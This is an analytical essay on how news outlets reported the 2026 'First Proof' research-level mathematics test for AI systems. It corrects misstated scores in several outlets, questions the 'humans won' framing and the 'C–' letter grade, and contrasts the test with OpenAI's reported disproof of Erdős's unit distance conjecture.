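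The "C–" in Scientific American appears only in the headline. The article describes language models as "useful—albeit deeply flawed" assistants and the results as "again mixed". The magazine had taken a similar view of the February round in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, which began by saying that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians".

Moskowitz's article for Harvard has the subheading "Humans still doing the heavy lifting". Much of the article is about the 30 referees and the mathematicians who come up with the questions, and the subheading is fair if it refers to their work rather than to a contest.

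Johnson reported the results in the Washington Post on 14 June under the headline "For centuries, math has been a human endeavor. Does AI mean it's over?" Castelvecchi had led with the best system's score of six out of ten, while Johnson led with the seven problems that at least one system solved. Johnson also quoted a statement from First Proof's editors that the results "show genuine capability". Both articles report the scores accurately, but someone who read only the headlines would probably not realize that they were about the same test.

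### What changed in the retelling

Several outlets then retold the *Nature* story with a stronger claim about humans. The headline of *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary from 14 June, ends "AI is not as good as humans". The summary also gives the number of problems that no system solved as four. The correct number is three, and the mistake probably comes from subtracting ProofCouncil's six solved problems from the total of ten.

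Two days later, *AI Fails Research-Level Math Test Designed To Stop Cheating* (Misra, 2026) reported on a "newly published study". The text still contains what looks like a drafting note suggesting a chart with "the human benchmark of 10 out of 10", but there was no such benchmark. First Proof released its own report on 10 June. *Nature* did not publish the test, only Castelvecchi's news article about the report.

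Two other versions draw on a story by the Indian broadcaster WION: ForUA's *Штучний інтелект поступився людям у математичному тесті* (2026), in Ukrainian, and AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект уступил людям в самом строгом математическом тесте* (2026), in Russian. Both headlines mean that AI lost to humans. The link to the WION story includes the words "humans score a perfect 10". Both versions state that human expertise must still be superior because professional mathematicians had already solved all the problems.

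Castelvecchi had reported the organisers' hope that future rounds would help mathematicians judge how useful AI could be for checking proofs or assisting with research. ForUA and AOinform also misreport this hope as the organisers' conclusion that AI has a long way to go before it can do these jobs.

Husain (2026) wrote about the test for Gulf News on 17 June. When shared, the article is titled *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, but the headline on the page is the milder "AI fails to match top mathematicians in landmark research-level test". Husain gives no score for any system, but writes that the published results were clear and that "not one model matched the standard of a top human mathematician". This presents Castelvecchi's own assessment as a result of the test.

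Husain also misstates why Google's Aletheia and the full Claude Mythos were missing. First Proof excluded them because they were not public, but Husain says it was because nobody could rule out human help, which was a problem with the February round.

By 18 June, Al Bayan had run the headline *علماء الرياضيات «يهزمون» الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which means "Mathematicians 'defeat' AI". The quotation marks around the verb are the newspaper's.

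### Did humans win?

No human took the ten-problem test. The editors accepted a problem only if its authors already had a proof, so a human score of ten out of ten was guaranteed.

The same method can make AI look unbeatable. In May, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. On a test of only those nine problems, the agent would have scored nine out of nine and mathematicians zero.

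The perfect human score also combines the work of 20 mathematicians, counting co-authors named in the official report, and none of them contributed to more than one of the ten proofs. The score slightly overstates the result, because Milojević and Sudakov had only a partial answer to Problem 3.

The authors worked in their own fields and took from a few hours to several months, while each system had 24 hours for all ten problems. The official report gives a usable estimate of the human time for six problems, and only Problem 7 would fit into a day. ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each solved three of those six. The comparison is rough because some of the human times include work on larger questions, but it gives little evidence that people would have won under the same conditions.

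The headline still has some merit. Specialists proved all ten results, at least in part, and no AI system did. A mathematician stuck on a lemma wants to know whether to ask a colleague or a machine, and doesn't much care whether the two had equal time. On Problems 4, 8 and 10, a specialist had a proof and none of the four systems produced one. The specialists were also more reliable, because their proofs held up when another expert checked them, whereas 22 of the 39 AI answers failed.

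I think this supports a narrower claim: some specialists had proofs that the public AI systems of May 2026 could not find in a day. It doesn't show that humans in general do better on such problems. No single mathematician would be expected to solve all ten, and a colleague chosen for having already solved the problem is not typical. The headline also referred to "AI", although the strongest unreleased systems did not take part.

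The October results show how odd the comparison is. First Proof reported that each of the ten new problems was solved by at least one of its five systems. If the five systems are scored together, as the 20 mathematicians were, they also get ten out of ten, which makes the October round a draw.

### What a human baseline would look like

Other tests have compared people and AI on the same questions. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to solve a simple test* describes a puzzle test on which more than 400 people averaged 60%, far above the best AI model at the time. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that five teenagers got full marks at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and that neither Google's nor OpenAI's system did. A year later, two Chinese companies said their models had answered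 all of that year's questions correctly, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. The human scores made "Humans beat AI" a meaningful headline in 2025 and made it possible to see when it stopped being true.

First Proof could do something similar:

- For each problem, recruit three specialists who have not seen the proof.
- Give them the same question and access to the literature, but no AI tools.
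- Collect whatever they have after 24 hours, after a week and after a month.
- Mix their answers with those of the AI systems and have the same referees grade them all without knowing who wrote what.

This would show how often a specialist can prove somebody else's lemma, and how long it takes. If the specialists solved eight problems in a day, the *Nature* headline would be right. If they solved three in a day and eight in a month, which is my guess, people would be better but much slower. A single mathematician attempting all ten problems would probably do very badly, since few people could understand questions in ten fields.

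The editors removed problems that AI models could solve but did not screen for what people could solve, so a fair comparison would also need to put those problems back.

The main obstacle is cost. At $500 a day each, 30 specialists working for a week would cost $75,000, about eight times the combined bill for the four AI systems. The 24-hour part alone would cost much less and would be enough to answer the most basic question. It would also have to happen before the solutions became public, so it is too late for the June problems.

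### The letter grade

Scientific American does not explain its "C–". On the usual American scale it corresponds to 70–72%, which fits seven problems out of ten. The grade therefore depends on whose result it is and on whether ProofCouncil gets credit for its missing answer to Problem 6:

| Result | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, June | 60% | D– |
| ProofCouncil, June, with credit for Problem 6 | 70% | C– |
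| UCLA Moonshot Harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, June | 50% | F |
| Momus, June | 10% | F |
| ProofCouncil, October | 90% | A– |

A score of 70% on a school exam shows that a student has learned most of the course, because the exam covers what the teacher taught and a good student should be able to answer the questions. First Proof is more like an exam from which the teacher has removed every question that last year's class could answer, so a low mark is poor evidence of how much of the subject a student knows.

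ProofCouncil would solve 64% of typical research lemmas, a D, if the April models could already solve a tenth of them, and 80%, a B–, if those models could solve half. We therefore can't infer from the letter grade how good the system is at them.

Grades would also be misleading over time. If every new batch left out the problems that earlier models could solve, AI could improve steadily and still get a C– each time.

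The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) argues more broadly that measuring AI with tests of human ability is "fundamentally misleading", because a high score does not make a machine more like a person, just as a calculator can do arithmetic without understanding it. This is a good objection to the letter grade, which suggests a mediocre student. Such a student would be unlikely to find a new proof for Problem 5, or to invent a theorem and cite it by number. It is a weaker objection to First Proof itself, because a correct proof is useful to a mathematician whether or not the system that wrote it thinks like a human.

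### The unit distance result three weeks earlier

In May, *Nature* had run the headline "AI cracks 80-year-old mathematics challenge — researchers are astonished". OpenAI (2026) had announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart if you place *n* points in the plane.

In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2*n* pairs. A finer grid does better. If the spacing is 1/√65, two points are 1 apart whenever the squares of their horizontal and vertical steps add up to 65. Since 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, each point now has 16 such neighbours, and there are about 8*n* pairs. Choosing the spacing well as *n* grows gives about

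$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many *n*, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. The model's construction replaces the whole-number grid with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory.

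In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the argument. They report that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the writing with help from OpenAI's coding agent. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote there that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation".

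An AI solved a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for 80 years. Three weeks later, four AI systems failed to prove three lemmas that mathematicians had proved in weeks or months. There are several reasons why these results don't contradict each other.

The models were different. OpenAI used an internal model for the unit distance problem, and First Proof tested only public ones.

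The two results also measure different things. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced a success, while First Proof chose ten problems in advance and counted the failures. DeepMind's 9 out of 353 is a success rate of under 3%. That rate can produce impressive results across hundreds of problems, but it would be a very poor score on First Proof.

How well AI does also depends on the area of mathematics. Quanta Magazine points out that most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. The three problems that no system solved in June were in metric geometry, tropical geometry and von Neumann algebras. Disproving a conjecture can also take only one good construction, as in Problem 7, which all four systems solved.

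Husain thought First Proof put the May result "in perspective", because an old puzzle is very different from a new research problem. They are different, but the old puzzle was by far the harder one for people. A problem's difficulty for mathematicians is only loosely related to its difficulty for AI, so neither headline was a good guide to what AI would be able to do next.
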